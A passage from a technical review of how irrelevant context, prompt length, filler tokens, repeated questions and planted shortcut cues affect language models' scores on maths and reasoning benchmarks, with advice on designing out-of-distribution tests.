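*Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early test of this kind, GSM-IC. The researchers took 100 GSM8K training problems that at least one of their prompting methods could solve, and inserted one irrelevant sentence into each, just before the question. They varied the sentence's topic, the people it mentions and the size of its number to produce 58,052 problems. They checked by hand that the sentences were acceptable English and left the answer unchanged.

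In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, so Jessica is 24. According to the added sentence, Claire's father was three times Jessica's age twenty years ago. This doesn't affect the answer, but it makes the father implausibly young. Jessica was 4 at the time, so he was 12 and would have been 14 when Claire was born, which might make a careful solver suspect a misprint.

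Shi and colleagues tested two OpenAI models of the time, Codex and GPT-3.5. Of the original problems that the models solved with the basic prompts, they solved at most 18% consistently with every type of added sentence. This standard is strict, because a model that solved each of a problem's 40 versions with an independent probability of 96% would solve all 40 only 20% of the time. For 99.7% of the problems, at least one of 20 attempts was correct. Accuracy improved when the prompt told the model it could ignore irrelevant information, or when the prompt's worked example contained some. The size of the number in the added sentence made little difference, but the sentence's overlap in wording with the rest of the problem did.

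### The kiwi problem

Mirzadeh and colleagues used distractors that are harder to dismiss. For GSM-NoOp, they added remarks to the GSM-Symbolic templates that sound relevant but require no operation. In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks double Friday's number, but five of them are a bit smaller than average. The problem asks how many kiwis he has. Size doesn't affect the count, so the answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

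Every model did worse on GSM-NoOp than on GSM-Symbolic. These are the average scores of five of them, in per cent:

| Model | GSM-Symbolic | GSM-NoOp | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 92.7 | 77.4 | −15.3 |
| o1-mini | 94.5 | 66.0 | −28.5 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 63.1 | −31.8 |
| Gemma2-27b-it | 88.3 | 30.0 | −58.3 |
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7 | 18.0 | −62.7 |

These drops are far larger than those from changed numbers, and chance can't explain them. Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that models turn statements into operations without understanding them. For example, models often multiplied when a problem mentioned a discount, whatever the context.

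Solved examples in the prompt mostly did not restore the lost accuracy. In one experiment, all eight examples were versions of the test problem with different numbers and without the irrelevant remark. Accuracy hardly changed for most of the models shown, although some weaker models improved a lot. In another experiment, the eight examples came from other GSM-NoOp problems, so every solution ignored an irrelevant remark. Llama3-8B's score stayed the same and Phi-3's fell slightly.

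Examples without a remark can't show a model how to treat one. If it takes the five small kiwis as a correction to the count, it can follow the examples and still subtract 5. The eight examples that each ignore a remark are better evidence, because they show the model the convention. But Mirzadeh and colleagues describe this result for only two small models, and it conflicts with GSM-IC, where a worked example with a distractor consistently helped. GSM-IC's distractors came from a limited set of templates, which may have made them easier to recognise.

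Distractors in solved examples can even lower a model's accuracy. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (Qiu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) added irrelevant numbers to solved examples, such as the weight of some marbles in a problem about how many there are, without changing the answers. Llama-2-7B did worse on maths problems as the share of altered examples rose. In a similar experiment with hard logic problems, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 57.8% to 51.9% when all eight examples contained extra facts in shuffled order. The newer Qwen3.5-27B fell only from 87.1% to 86.6%. Small, older models therefore seem especially bad at learning from such examples, so their failure on GSM-NoOp is a poor guide to how other models would do.

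Models also use the distractor's number in wrong answers to other GSM-NoOp problems. In one, Liam buys school supplies for a total of $291, and the problem includes the irrelevant detail that prices were 10% lower last year. The question is how much he should pay now. The o1-preview model took off 10% and answered $261.90, which is wrong because "now" rules out last year's prices.

Another problem is less clear. Somebody buys ten loaves of bread at $9 each and ten muffins at $3 each, and the question is how much more the loaves cost "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The intended answer is 90 − 30 = $60. Both o1 models left out the donated items and answered 63 − 24 = $39. A donation doesn't change what the bread cost, but the word "if" suggests that it should, and some human readers would probably do the same calculation.

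### An audit of the distractors

If many GSM-NoOp problems are like the one about the muffins, the benchmark's scores partly measure how models handle unclear questions. A rerun in March 2026 examined this possibility with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Mirzadeh and colleagues never released the GSM-NoOp data, so the rerun used Claude Opus 4.6 to write a new distractor for each of 1,000 GSM-Symbolic problems, with the published examples as a guide. On the 945 usable problems that resulted, accuracy fell about as far as in the original study.

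The authors then had GPT-5.5 label each of the 945 distractors as truly irrelevant, ambiguous or actually relevant. It labelled only 117 as truly irrelevant. On those 117 problems, the models scored just 0 to 2 points lower than they did without distractors, and none of these differences was statistically significant. One distractor labelled irrelevant was a discount on purchases of 50 or more anchors, in a problem where the customer buys fewer. One not labelled irrelevant changed three of a basketball player's baskets from three-pointers to two-pointers, which could well change his score. The authors conclude that it was reasonable for the models to infer that the added details mattered, because people don't usually mention details that are irrelevant to their question.

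This is good evidence that these three models can ignore a clearly irrelevant remark. A score near 95% on 117 problems has a standard error of about 2 points, so the test could miss a real drop of 3 or 4 points but not one of 30. The result is weaker evidence about the original benchmark. The similar drop on the unfiltered problems suggests that the two sets of distractors are alike, but nobody can check how many of the original distractors were ambiguous without the original data.

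The two auditing models also disagreed about what counts as irrelevant. Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 36% of the distractors, and GPT-5.5 accepted 12%. Their Cohen's kappa was only 0.32, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If kappa was calculated on decisions to accept or reject a distractor, the auditors agreed on about 73% of the distractors, compared with the 61% expected by chance.

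However, the low kappa may mostly reflect GPT-5.5's stricter standard. The acceptance rates differed so much that kappa could not have exceeded 0.40 even if Opus had accepted everything that GPT-5.5 did. The drop was also indistinguishable from zero on the larger set that Opus accepted, so the result is the same under either auditor's standard.

More seriously, both filters may have kept the easiest distractors. The auditors are also language models, so a remark that one model mistakenly uses may be one that another calls ambiguous. The filter would then remove genuine errors along with unclear questions. GPT-5.5 rejected a remark that some goods had been on sale for €12 each last month, and another about how much the same bags held last season. If the question is about the present, these remarks are no more ambiguous than last year's prices in the problem about Liam's shopping, which o1-preview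 got wrong.

In *Iterative LLM-Based Generation and Refinement of Distracting Conditions in Math Word Problems*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 Turbo write distractors and revise any that didn't make the problem harder. Llama-2-7B scored 62.0% on GSM8K and 40.2% on the new problems, a drop of 21.8 points, compared with about 6 points on two earlier sets of variants. The 62.0% is surprisingly high for that model, which is a reason for some caution about these figures. The method also relies on a language model to confirm that each answer stays the same, so some of the drop may come from wrong answer keys.

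Human reviewers can check more independently whether a distractor is irrelevant. For *EXCISE* (2026), two doctoral students at a medical school each reviewed 100 medical exam questions with an added distractor. Neither found a case where the added sentence changed the correct option. Such distractors still changed models' answers, most often when the model was already undecided between the correct option and the one the distractor favoured. However, the models were all open ones, and multiple-choice medical questions are quite different from calculations.

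### How people read a pointless detail

The ambiguity argument depends on people, too, expecting the five small kiwis to matter. *Overinformative Question Answering by Humans and Machines* (2023) provides some indirect support for this. In its experiments, people answering a question added details that they thought would be relevant to the person asking. If speakers choose details in this way, listeners have good reason to assume that a detail matters. But the experiments did not test how people read maths problems.

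School problems may strengthen the expectation, because most of them contain only the numbers the solver needs, so using every number usually works. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspect that models learned the same habit from their training data. Shi and colleagues cite psychological studies in which irrelevant information made some children, and even adults, less accurate at solving problems. A drop in accuracy alone therefore doesn't distinguish a model from a person who can reason.

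Mirzadeh and colleagues report no human scores for GSM-NoOp, so we don't know how many people would answer 185. A benchmark builder could give people the problem, and could also give the model a version stating that Oliver keeps the small kiwis and counts them. A model that still answers 185 is turning numbers into operations regardless of what the text means. If it switches to 190, it had probably misunderstood the question, although the clarification also makes the distractor easier to ignore.

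### Distractors that cannot affect the answer

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, built a benchmark, GSM-DC, in which relevance is determined by how each problem is constructed instead of by judgement. Each problem is represented as a graph whose nodes are quantities, with an arrow from each quantity to those that depend on it. A program picks the path to the answer and then adds distractor quantities. Arrows can lead from the path to a distractor but never back, so no distractor can influence the answer.

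In one example, the Arts Campus has 3 T&T supermarkets and the Science Park has one more Zion Market than that. The Arts Campus has four times as many meat markets as the Science Park has Zion Markets, so the answer is 4 × (3 + 1) = 16. One distractor gives the number of T&T supermarkets on the Engineering Campus. Another defines the number of seafood supermarkets as a sum that includes the meat markets, so it depends on the answer but isn't needed to find it.

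The scoring program checks the written steps as well as the final answer. A solution passes the path test only if it includes every quantity on the path and no others, so the test directly detects whether the model has used a distractor. The stricter step test also requires correct arithmetic throughout.

Accuracy fell steadily as the number of distractors grew. When the number of distractors in five-step problems rose from one to fifteen, the share of problems in which Grok-3-Beta got every step right fell from 43% to 19%, and GPT-4.1's share fell from 26% to 2%. Each figure comes from 100 problems. Yang and colleagues describe the rise in errors as a power law, with an exponent of 0.49 for Grok-3-Beta on these problems. That exponent doesn't match their figures, because it implies that the error rate would grow by a factor of 15^0.49 ≈ 3.8, but it rose from 57% to 81%, a factor of about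 1.4.

Final answers were right more often than the complete working was. This may be partly because GSM-DC keeps only the remainder after division by 5, so that 16 becomes 1, and a guess is right about a fifth of the time. The content of the distractors may not be the only cause of the decline, because fifteen extra statements also make the prompt much longer and the program shuffles them among the needed ones.

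Yang and colleagues also trained a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, on 30,000 problems with up to 15 steps. They varied the difficulty of the distractors in the training data, mainly by changing how many there were. The table gives the percentage of problems on which the model got every step right:

| Distractors in training | Up to 15 steps, test without distractors | Up to 15 steps, test with distractors | 16 to 22 steps, test without distractors | 16 to 22 steps, test with distractors |
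|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0 | 35.9 | 17.1 | 13.2 |
| Light | 67.3 | 64.8 | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| Hard | 82.3 | 78.0 | 19.9 | 18.6 |

On problems of familiar length, distractors lowered the model's accuracy by 46 points if it had never seen any in training, but by only 4 points after training with hard ones. Most of the drop in this test therefore came from unfamiliarity with distractors. Training with hard distractors helped little on problems with more steps than those in training, where accuracy stayed below 20%. Training with light distractors lowered accuracy on clean problems by almost 15 points, and the reason is unclear.

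Fine-tuning can clearly fix this kind of weakness when the training and test distractors come from the same generator, although Mirzadeh and colleagues doubted that it could. This experiment did not test whether a model trained on supermarket graphs would also ignore a remark about small kiwis.

### Length without distracting content

The remark about the kiwis adds only about a dozen tokens. Documents and chat histories can add thousands, and then length itself may become a problem. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the effect of length in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They split each problem into the facts and the question and put padding between them. The padding was essays, blank space or masked tokens, which the model can't attend to but which still shift the positions of later tokens. In a separate test, they had models copy out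 the original problem word for word to check that the models could still find it.

Even blank space caused errors. In one example, x₁ = 100, x₂ = x₁ and x₃ = x₂ + 46. The model correctly answered 146. With 25,000 spaces before the question, it worked out that x₂ equals 100, but then wrote that it didn't have the value of x₂ and couldn't answer.

Masked padding also lowered GSM8K scores. With 30,000 masked tokens, accuracy fell 19.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B (from 86.1%) and 15.1 points for Mistral-7B (from 64.5%). With 3,750 masked tokens, each lost only about 2 points. Length is therefore unlikely to explain the drops on GSM-NoOp, where the added text is hundreds of times shorter. Blank space had a less uniform effect on larger models. GPT-4o lost 7 to 8.5 points on GSM8K, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6 to 9.

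Du and colleagues also found a partial remedy. They had Mistral-7B copy the relevant facts out of a long prompt and then solve the problem in a new, short one. On GSM8K problems padded with 26,250 tokens of essays, this raised its score from 35.5% to 66.7%. The model could evidently find the facts and use them, so its low score on the long prompts doesn't mean that it lacked a method for solving the problems.

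Liu (2026) objects in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* that masking isn't a neutral way to add length. Liu hid statements such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in padding made of random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence, and asked for the code. With 32,000 tokens of visible padding, Qwen2.5-1.5B found the code in 96% to 99% of cases, but in only 48% to 54% when Liu masked the same padding. The visible text did almost no harm, so the masking itself must have caused the failures. Masking leaves a long gap in the position numbers, which models never encounter in training.

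Blank space also seems to do more harm than ordinary text of the same length. Liu gave the same model questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The model scored 59.1% without padding, 57.5% with neutral text in a prompt of about 4,000 tokens, 53.9% with that text masked and 36.0% with blank space in place of the text. Du and colleagues' results with masking and blank space therefore probably overstate the effect of length. But looking up a code requires no reasoning, and Liu didn't try longer neutral padding on MMLU. Liu accepts that length may still impair reasoning.

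### Competition for attention

Liu's explanation is that added text matters when it competes with the needed information for the model's attention. A transformer gives every earlier token a score for its relevance to the next step and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. If the needed statement has score *s* and the other tokens have scores *s*ⱼ, the statement's share is:

*a* = exp(*s*) / (exp(*s*) + Σ exp(*s*ⱼ))

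Suppose exp(*s*) is 1 for the needed statement and 0.0001 for each unrelated token. A thousand unrelated tokens reduce the statement's share of attention to 1/1.1, or 91%, and 32,000 reduce it to 24%. A single other statement with the same score as the needed one reduces the share to 50%. Attention spreads out as a prompt grows, but a few statements with similar scores can reduce the needed statement's share as much as thousands of unrelated tokens.

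Liu's measurements mostly fit this explanation. When statements about other secret codes replaced the neutral padding, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% on prompts of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. In tests of five models on shorter prompts, the share of attention on the needed statement accounted for 35% to 58% of the variation in how much the added text reduced accuracy, while prompt length accounted for 2% to 8%. This evidence is correlational, because Liu did not change the attention shares directly and measure the effect on accuracy.

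The experiment also mixes competition with ambiguity. Most of the harm came from conflicting statements about the same object. If a prompt gives the river's code as 4821 in one place and 7310 in another, even a perfect reader has to guess. The models still did worse than guessing evenly between the two codes. In prompts of about 2,000 tokens, one such contradiction cut Qwen2.5-1.5B's probability for the intended code to about a quarter, whereas an even guess would have halved it.

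Accuracy stayed between 97% and 100% on prompts of up to about 2,000 tokens that contained no contradiction, even though these prompts were full of codes for other objects. Similar statements therefore had little effect on accuracy in this task as long as the question remained clear.

### Moving the needed information

Padding between the facts and the question makes the prompt longer and also moves the facts further from the question. Du and colleagues separated these effects by putting the blank space before the facts, so that the facts stayed next to the question. With 30,000 tokens of padding, Llama-3.1-8B still lost up to 20 points and Mistral-7B up to 17. They conclude that distance from the question isn't the main cause of the drop.

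Their figures suggest, however, that the distance between the facts and the question does matter. With the same amount of blank space between the two, Llama lost 48 points on a task that involved adding three variables, and Mistral lost 30 on GSM8K. Moving the facts next to the question more than halved Llama's largest loss and nearly halved Mistral's. This comparison is rough, since the largest losses in the two arrangements may come from different tasks.

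A fact's position is less likely to matter in a short word problem, where an extra sentence moves it by only a few words. It matters more when an OOD split puts problems inside long documents while the ID test presents them on their own. The benchmark's builder can place each fact at the beginning, middle and end of the same document and compare accuracy. Length and wording are the same in every version, so they cannot have caused any difference.

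### Newer models and harder problems

Most of these controlled experiments use small or older models. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, tested more capable reasoning models on 11 benchmarks, each with several kinds of added text. One kind was a random document, another was an unrelated chat history, and a third was a distractor that a language model had written for the specific question. These are four models' scores on the 2025 AIME, in per cent:

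| Model | No added text | Random document | Random chat | Written distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 93.0 | 86.7 | 85.4 | 90.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.0 | 69.8 | 69.3 | 41.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 82.7 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 59.3 |

A random document is unlikely to make a competition problem ambiguous, so unclear questions probably don't explain the drops in that column. The three larger models lost 6 to 7 points, or about two of the competition's 30 problems. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 12 points with a random document. But Lee and colleagues did not include neutral text of the same length, so we can't tell from their scores whether the content of the documents or the length of the prompt caused the drops.

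The written distractors are harder to judge. Lee and colleagues filtered out distractors that might help solve the problem, which removed only 2.7% of the data. In the March 2026 audit, GPT-5.5 rejected 88% of the distractors that another model had written, although it applied a different standard. Some of DeepSeek-R1's 35-point drop may therefore come from distractors that changed what the question seemed to mean.

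The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 80%, is a relative change in a harmonic mean, which one very low score can dominate. The figure comes from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, whose average fell 26 points, from 32.4 to 6.3. Its score on one test of tool use fell from 10.2% to 0.8%. If that score had stayed the same, the average would have fallen to 18.6.

Capable models can also fail on much easier problems. In *BanglaMATH*, Prama, Danforth and Dodds (2025) added distracting information to school problems in Bangla, which easily misled Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3, the two best models they tested. Both models were at least 6.5% more accurate on English translations of the original problems, so Bangla may have made the distractors harder to ignore.

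## Irrelevant tokens that make generalisation look better

Extra text can also make the measured generalisation gap too small. It can let the model do more computation before it answers, or contain a cue that reveals the answer. The score can also stay high because only the extra text is new and the problems are familiar. A skewed distribution of answers can shrink the measured gap too.

### Room to compute before the answer

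A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, and the calculations at one token can draw on those at earlier tokens. Filler tokens with no content, such as a row of dots between the question and the answer, therefore give the model extra places to do intermediate calculations.

In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) showed that a transformer can learn to use the extra computation that filler tokens allow. They trained a model with only 34 million parameters to check whether any three codes in a list add up to zero, adding each digit separately and keeping only the last digit of each sum. In the list 05, 75, 22, 13, the last three codes qualify because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both end in 0. Each filler dot can compute the sum of one pair, and a later layer can check for a third code that brings the total to zero.

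On hard versions of the task, the model scored perfectly with dots and badly without them, even after five times as many training steps. But it learned to use the dots only when its training data also included solutions with all the pair sums written out. Commercial models of the time, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, gained nothing from filler on ordinary question-answering and maths tests.

Some larger models now benefit from filler without special training. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, tested two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, on questions with a hidden intermediate step. In one system of equations, bec = 50 and cad = 2bec − 21, and the question asks for 2cad − 29. The solver has to find that cad is 79 before it can reach the answer, 129. The researchers told the models to answer immediately, without any working, and showed them five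 solved examples that also contained filler. These are the scores without and with filler, in per cent:

| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Add a number to a recalled fact | 54 → 72 | not reported |
| Add two recalled facts | 21.1 → 24.1 | 27.3 → 35.6 |
| Find a letter in a recalled name | 61 → 70 | 69 → 75 |
| Solve a system of equations (easier version for Kimi K2) | 31.1 → 61.0 | 18.4 → 36.4 |

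Filler helped only when it came between the question and the answer, not before the question, which makes sense because calculations at earlier tokens can't use a question that comes later. Dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well, but scrambled sequences did worse. Qwen 3 480B, another large model, gained 4 points on the letter task but nothing on addition.

Brauer and colleagues also tested Kimi K2.5, a model trained to reason at length, and told it not to reason in words. After seeing examples, it wrote the filler itself in 71% of attempts. On those attempts, its accuracy on systems of equations rose from 28.7% to 39.2% with 25 dots and to 45.8% with a count to 25. Counting only those attempts could favour easier problems, but accuracy rose by a similar amount, from 31% to 46%, when the researchers supplied the filler.

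An effect of this size could hide a model's weakness on new problems. Suppose an ID test presents systems of equations plainly, while an OOD test with new coefficients uses a worksheet layout with a dotted line before the answer. If the new coefficients halve DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31.1% to 15.6%, and the dots then nearly double it as they did in the experiment, the OOD score would be about 30.5%, leaving a generalisation gap of less than one point.

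### Where filler does not help

The same model does not always benefit from filler. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) added periods after the question and found no improvement. They told seven models, including DeepSeek V3, not to reason and tested them on benchmarks such as GSM8K and MATH and on multiple-choice tests. Neither the model nor the position of the filler explains why their result differs from Brauer and colleagues' result.

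The choice of tasks is a more likely explanation. Brauer and colleagues chose questions that require the model to work out an intermediate value without writing it down, and even on these, DeepSeek V3's gains ranged from 3 to 30 points. Many questions in general benchmarks depend more on recall, or take several steps that each build on the last. Filler gives the model more positions for parallel calculations but doesn't add layers, so it may help little with a long chain of steps.

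The prompts also differed. Brauer and colleagues included examples with filler and tried several amounts of it, while Leviathan and colleagues told the models to ignore the periods and used only enough to match another prompt's length. The two studies don't show how much each of these differences matters.

Other results make it hard to give a simple rule. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports gains from filler of up to 12.4 points on two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and ARC, with smaller models tending to gain more. The effect also depended on the type of filler. More than 64 padding tokens, which developers normally use to make inputs equally long, severely lowered the accuracy of every model except Llama-3.1-8B. The 12.4-point gain is the largest from a comparison of many types and amounts of filler, so it overstates what a typical choice would achieve.

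Filler is less likely to matter when a model writes out its reasoning, because the model already has many tokens in which to compute. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (Wang and Reid, 2026) collected several solutions to the same problem from each of 25 models, and paired short and long solutions that followed the same plan. On MATH problems, the longer solutions of 13 independently trained reasoning models were 0.5 points less accurate on average. In the DeepSeek-R1-Distill family, longer solutions were 1.9 points more accurate, and the extra text in the successful ones more often included checks of the result.

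Wang and Reid also gave four models written reasoning with every number blanked out and had them complete the answer. Wordier reasoning helped, but meaningless filler of the same length produced none of the gain. This suggests that filler is a poor substitute for useful reasoning text, but it doesn't contradict Brauer and colleagues' results, because their models had no written reasoning to work from.

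### Repeating the question

Repeating the question adds no information either, but it helps more reliably. Leviathan and colleagues gave models the whole prompt twice in a row. Performance improved significantly in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test, and fell significantly in none. At their threshold of *p* < 0.1, chance alone would produce about seven significant results, roughly half of them losses.

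The order of the tokens is again the likely reason. If a multiple-choice prompt lists the options before the question, the model processes the options without having seen the question. When the prompt is repeated, the model processes the options again with the question already in context. Consistent with this explanation, the gains were larger when the options came first. In an extreme case, where the task was to find the 25th name in a list of 50, repeating the prompt raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 21% to 97%.

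When the models reasoned step by step, only 5 of 28 comparisons showed a significant improvement, and one showed a loss. The effect may also vary between models. In *mmPISA-bench* (2026), a test in 43 languages, repetition helped a GPT model that answered without reasoning but didn't help Claude Haiku. Leviathan and colleagues, however, had found improvements for every model they tested, including the older Claude 3 Haiku.

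A test builder who changes the format can repeat the question without noticing. For example, a prompt might read "Solve 7x + 5 = 26. In other words, seven times a number, plus five, makes twenty-six." If the ID test gives only the equation, the OOD test differs from it in both the coefficient and the repetition. The new coefficient may lower the score, while the repetition may raise it.

### A shortcut that survives the shift

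Suppose the program that writes the toy equations also prints a sheet number, and somebody sorted the problems by answer before numbering the sheets, so that each sheet number matches the answer. A training problem might then read "Sheet 7. Solve 3x + 5 = 26." A model can get every training problem right by copying the sheet number. If the builder uses the same program to write test problems with new coefficients, one might read "Sheet 3. Solve 7x + 5 = 26." The model can still copy the sheet number and get a perfect OOD score without solving any equations.

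Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, planted cues like this. They trained small transformers from scratch to evaluate nested expressions, writing out every step and keeping only the last digit of each number. In training, a cue somewhere in the written steps always agreed with the correct answer. In the OOD test, the researchers removed this correlation but kept the form of the problems.

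In one version, the model evaluates an inner expression, squares the result twice and adds another number. If the inner expression gives 7, the squares end in 9 and then 1. The training problem adds 6, so the answer is 7 again. The researchers chose the added number this way for every training problem, so copying the inner result always worked. In the OOD test, the added number might be 4, which makes the correct answer 5, but a model that copies the inner result still answers 7.

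Yang and colleagues tried six such cues, with 300 ID and 300 OOD problems for each. As a control, they trained a recursive model, which solves each inner problem in a separate context and passes back only the result, so it never receives the cue. The table gives percentages:

| Planted cue | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | OOD answers that match the cue | OOD accuracy of the recursive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
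| Result of an inner expression | 100.0 | 7.0 | 92.7 | 87.3 |
| Number inside a helper step | 99.7 | 0.3 | 99.3 | 86.0 |
| Sum of the first three inner results | 100.0 | 10.3 | 88.0 | 95.7 |
| Sum of the last three inner results | 100.0 | 1.0 | 79.7 | 99.7 |
| Sum of the positions of zeros | 100.0 | 14.7 | 69.7 | 97.0 |
| Odd or even position of the answer | 100.0 | 9.7 | 90.3 | 99.7 |

The recursive model's scores show that the OOD problems were still solvable, so greater difficulty can't explain the collapse. Most of the wrong answers also matched the cue. This is weaker evidence in the last row, where the answer is yes or no, so every wrong answer must match the cue. But guessing would have scored about 50% there, so a score of 9.7% still shows that the model relied on the cue.

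The ID test also used new expressions, and the models scored almost 100% on them because the cue still worked. An OOD split could fail in the same way. A builder might hold out every expression whose inner result is 7 and call them problems with an unseen value. If the added number still brought the answer back to 7, a model that learned to copy would score close to 100%, and the builder would report successful generalisation. Changing the added number from 6 to 4 would reveal the failure.

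Breaking the cue in only some of the problems can also give a misleading result. With the first cue in the table, a split that kept the link in 80% of problems and broke it in 20% would give a score of about 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 7 = 81%. The model nearly always copies, but this score would make it look as if it generalises fairly well and makes some mistakes.

Yang and colleagues also explain why a good ID score is no protection. They define a shortcut as a rule that fits all the training data and has a shorter description than the intended method. Suppose a learner chooses the shortest rule that fits *n* randomly drawn training examples, and this rule takes *k* bits to describe. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate on new problems from the same procedure is at most:

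(*k* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / *n*

For a 100-bit rule, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the limit on the error rate is about 0.7%. This limit applies to both a copying rule and the intended method, and it is lower for whichever is shorter. But it holds only for problems generated by the training procedure, in which the cue still works.

These experiments are an extreme case because the cue was right in every training example, so nothing in the data favoured the intended method. Cues in real data are usually less reliable. The researchers also left out designs in which the recursive model could learn the shortcut from its own input. The results therefore don't show that recursive models avoid shortcuts in general.

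### New background around familiar problems

A split can also be easy because it changes only text that is irrelevant to the answer. Li (2026) used such a split in *A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance* to study whether a general measure of what a model has learned in pretraining predicts its OOD accuracy. The design of the split also helps explain what such an accuracy score means.

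Each sequence has 64 tokens, and the first 58 are background. The last six include two tokens from a set of 16, which Li divided into two groups. They also include a label for whether the two tokens belong to the same group, though in some sequences the label is random. For the OOD split, Li permuted the background tokens and changed how they repeat, but kept the same rule for the last six tokens.

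There are only 16 × 16 = 256 ordered pairs of these tokens. In one of Li's datasets, 95% of the 50,000 training sequences follow the rule. If all pairs are equally common, each occurs about 186 times. A model could store the answer for each pair, ignore the background and do as well on the OOD split as a model that had learned the two groups. A high score would show that the model tolerates new backgrounds, but it would be only weak evidence that the model can handle pairs missing from the training data.

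Li's results fit this interpretation. A second dataset had a more regular background, but only 10% of its sequences followed the rule. Li trained a model on each dataset, then trained a small classifier to predict the label from the model's internal state. OOD accuracy was higher for the dataset with more rule-following sequences in two of three runs, by 25 and 47 points, and 0.6 points lower in the third. When Li made the rule equally common in both datasets but kept the difference in background, the average difference in OOD accuracy fell to 0.6 points. There were only three runs, but the OOD score seems to have depended mainly on how often the relevant pairs appeared in the training data.

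A builder could test new pairs by holding some out, as with coefficients. This could mean removing 40 pairs from training in both orders while keeping each token in many other pairs. The background could stay the same.

Yang and colleagues prove that if a model is correct on its training data and its answer depends only on the relevant part of the input, it stays correct when that part appears in new surroundings. The result doesn't cover relevant parts that never occurred in training. Putting equations in new surroundings tests whether the surroundings affect the answer. If the equations come from the training set, the test provides no evidence about new equations. If they come from the ID test, it provides evidence about new equations of the kind the ID test already covers, but not about new coefficients.

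A low score on a background-only split is more informative than a high one. It shows that irrelevant tokens affect the model's answers, perhaps because the model never trained with distractors. This sensitivity can matter a great deal when the model is used.

### Checks on a high score

The simplest check is to remove the problem and see whether the added tokens alone predict the answer. For the toy equations, the model would receive "Sheet 7" without the equation. Guessing would score 5%, with a standard error of about 1.1 points on 400 problems. A score of 12% would therefore be a clear warning, and 100% would mean that the sheet number is enough to determine the answer.

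The builder should run this check in two ways. Prompting the model under test shows whether it can answer from the cue alone, but it may fail only because the shortened prompt is unfamiliar. Training a fresh model on the added tokens and correct answers, then testing it on separate problems, shows whether the cue is present.

A low score doesn't rule out every shortcut, because a cue can depend on both the added text and the problem. Suppose the sheet number is x + b. For 3x + 5 = 26 it would be 12, and a model could subtract 5 to get 7 without using the coefficient or the right-hand side. If x and b both run from 1 to 20, the best guess from the sheet number alone would be right 39 times in 400, or 9.75%. The baseline is 5%, while a model that used both the sheet number and b could score 100%.

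The builder therefore also has to change each suspected cue so that it no longer indicates the correct answer, while leaving the problem itself unchanged. In the sheet example, the builder gives the same equation a new sheet number that differs from the correct answer. The builder should also check whether the model's answer changes with the number, as in the test for distractors.

The best approach is to break the cues one at a time and then all together. A model that loses one cue may still get the answer from another, so a stable score after a single change doesn't prove that it uses the intended method. For instance, if the sheet number and the file name both contain the answer, changing only one may have no effect.

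Filler needs a different check because it can improve results without containing any cue. The builder can run the same problems with 0, 10, 25, 50 and 100 dots, first before the question and then between the question and the answer. A gain only in the second position would match what Brauer and colleagues found and suggest that the model uses the extra tokens to compute. A gain in both positions would suggest another cause, such as the changed layout. The instructions and answer format should stay the same throughout. The builder should test the model both with and without written reasoning, since a gain may appear only when it has to answer immediately.

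## Separating novelty from the effect of added tokens

To separate the effect of new coefficients from that of added text, the benchmark builder needs four sets of problems: one with neither change, one with only new coefficients, one with only added text, and one with both. Clinical researchers use the same design when they test two treatments by giving some patients both, some only one or the other, and some neither.

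### Four sets instead of two

Suppose the training equations use coefficients from 2 to 9 but never 7, and the added text is a remark about the worksheet. One problem from each set could look like this:

| | Plain | With added text |
|---|---|---|
| Seen coefficient | Solve 8x + 5 = 61. | Solve 8x + 5 = 61. The worksheet has 12 pages. |
| Unseen coefficient | Solve 7x + 5 = 54. | Solve 7x + 5 = 54. The worksheet has 12 pages. |

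The answer is always 7. All four sets contain new problems, so "seen" refers only to the coefficient. Half of the seen problems would use 6 instead of 8, which keeps the numbers about as large as in the unseen row. The remarks should come from the same pool in both rows, because otherwise they might be harder to ignore in one row.

In an invented example, a model gets these scores, in per cent:

| | Plain | With added text | Cost of the text |
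|---|---|---|---|
| Seen coefficients | 90 | 78 | 12 |
| Unseen coefficients | 84 | 70 | 14 |
| Cost of new coefficients | 6 | 8 | |

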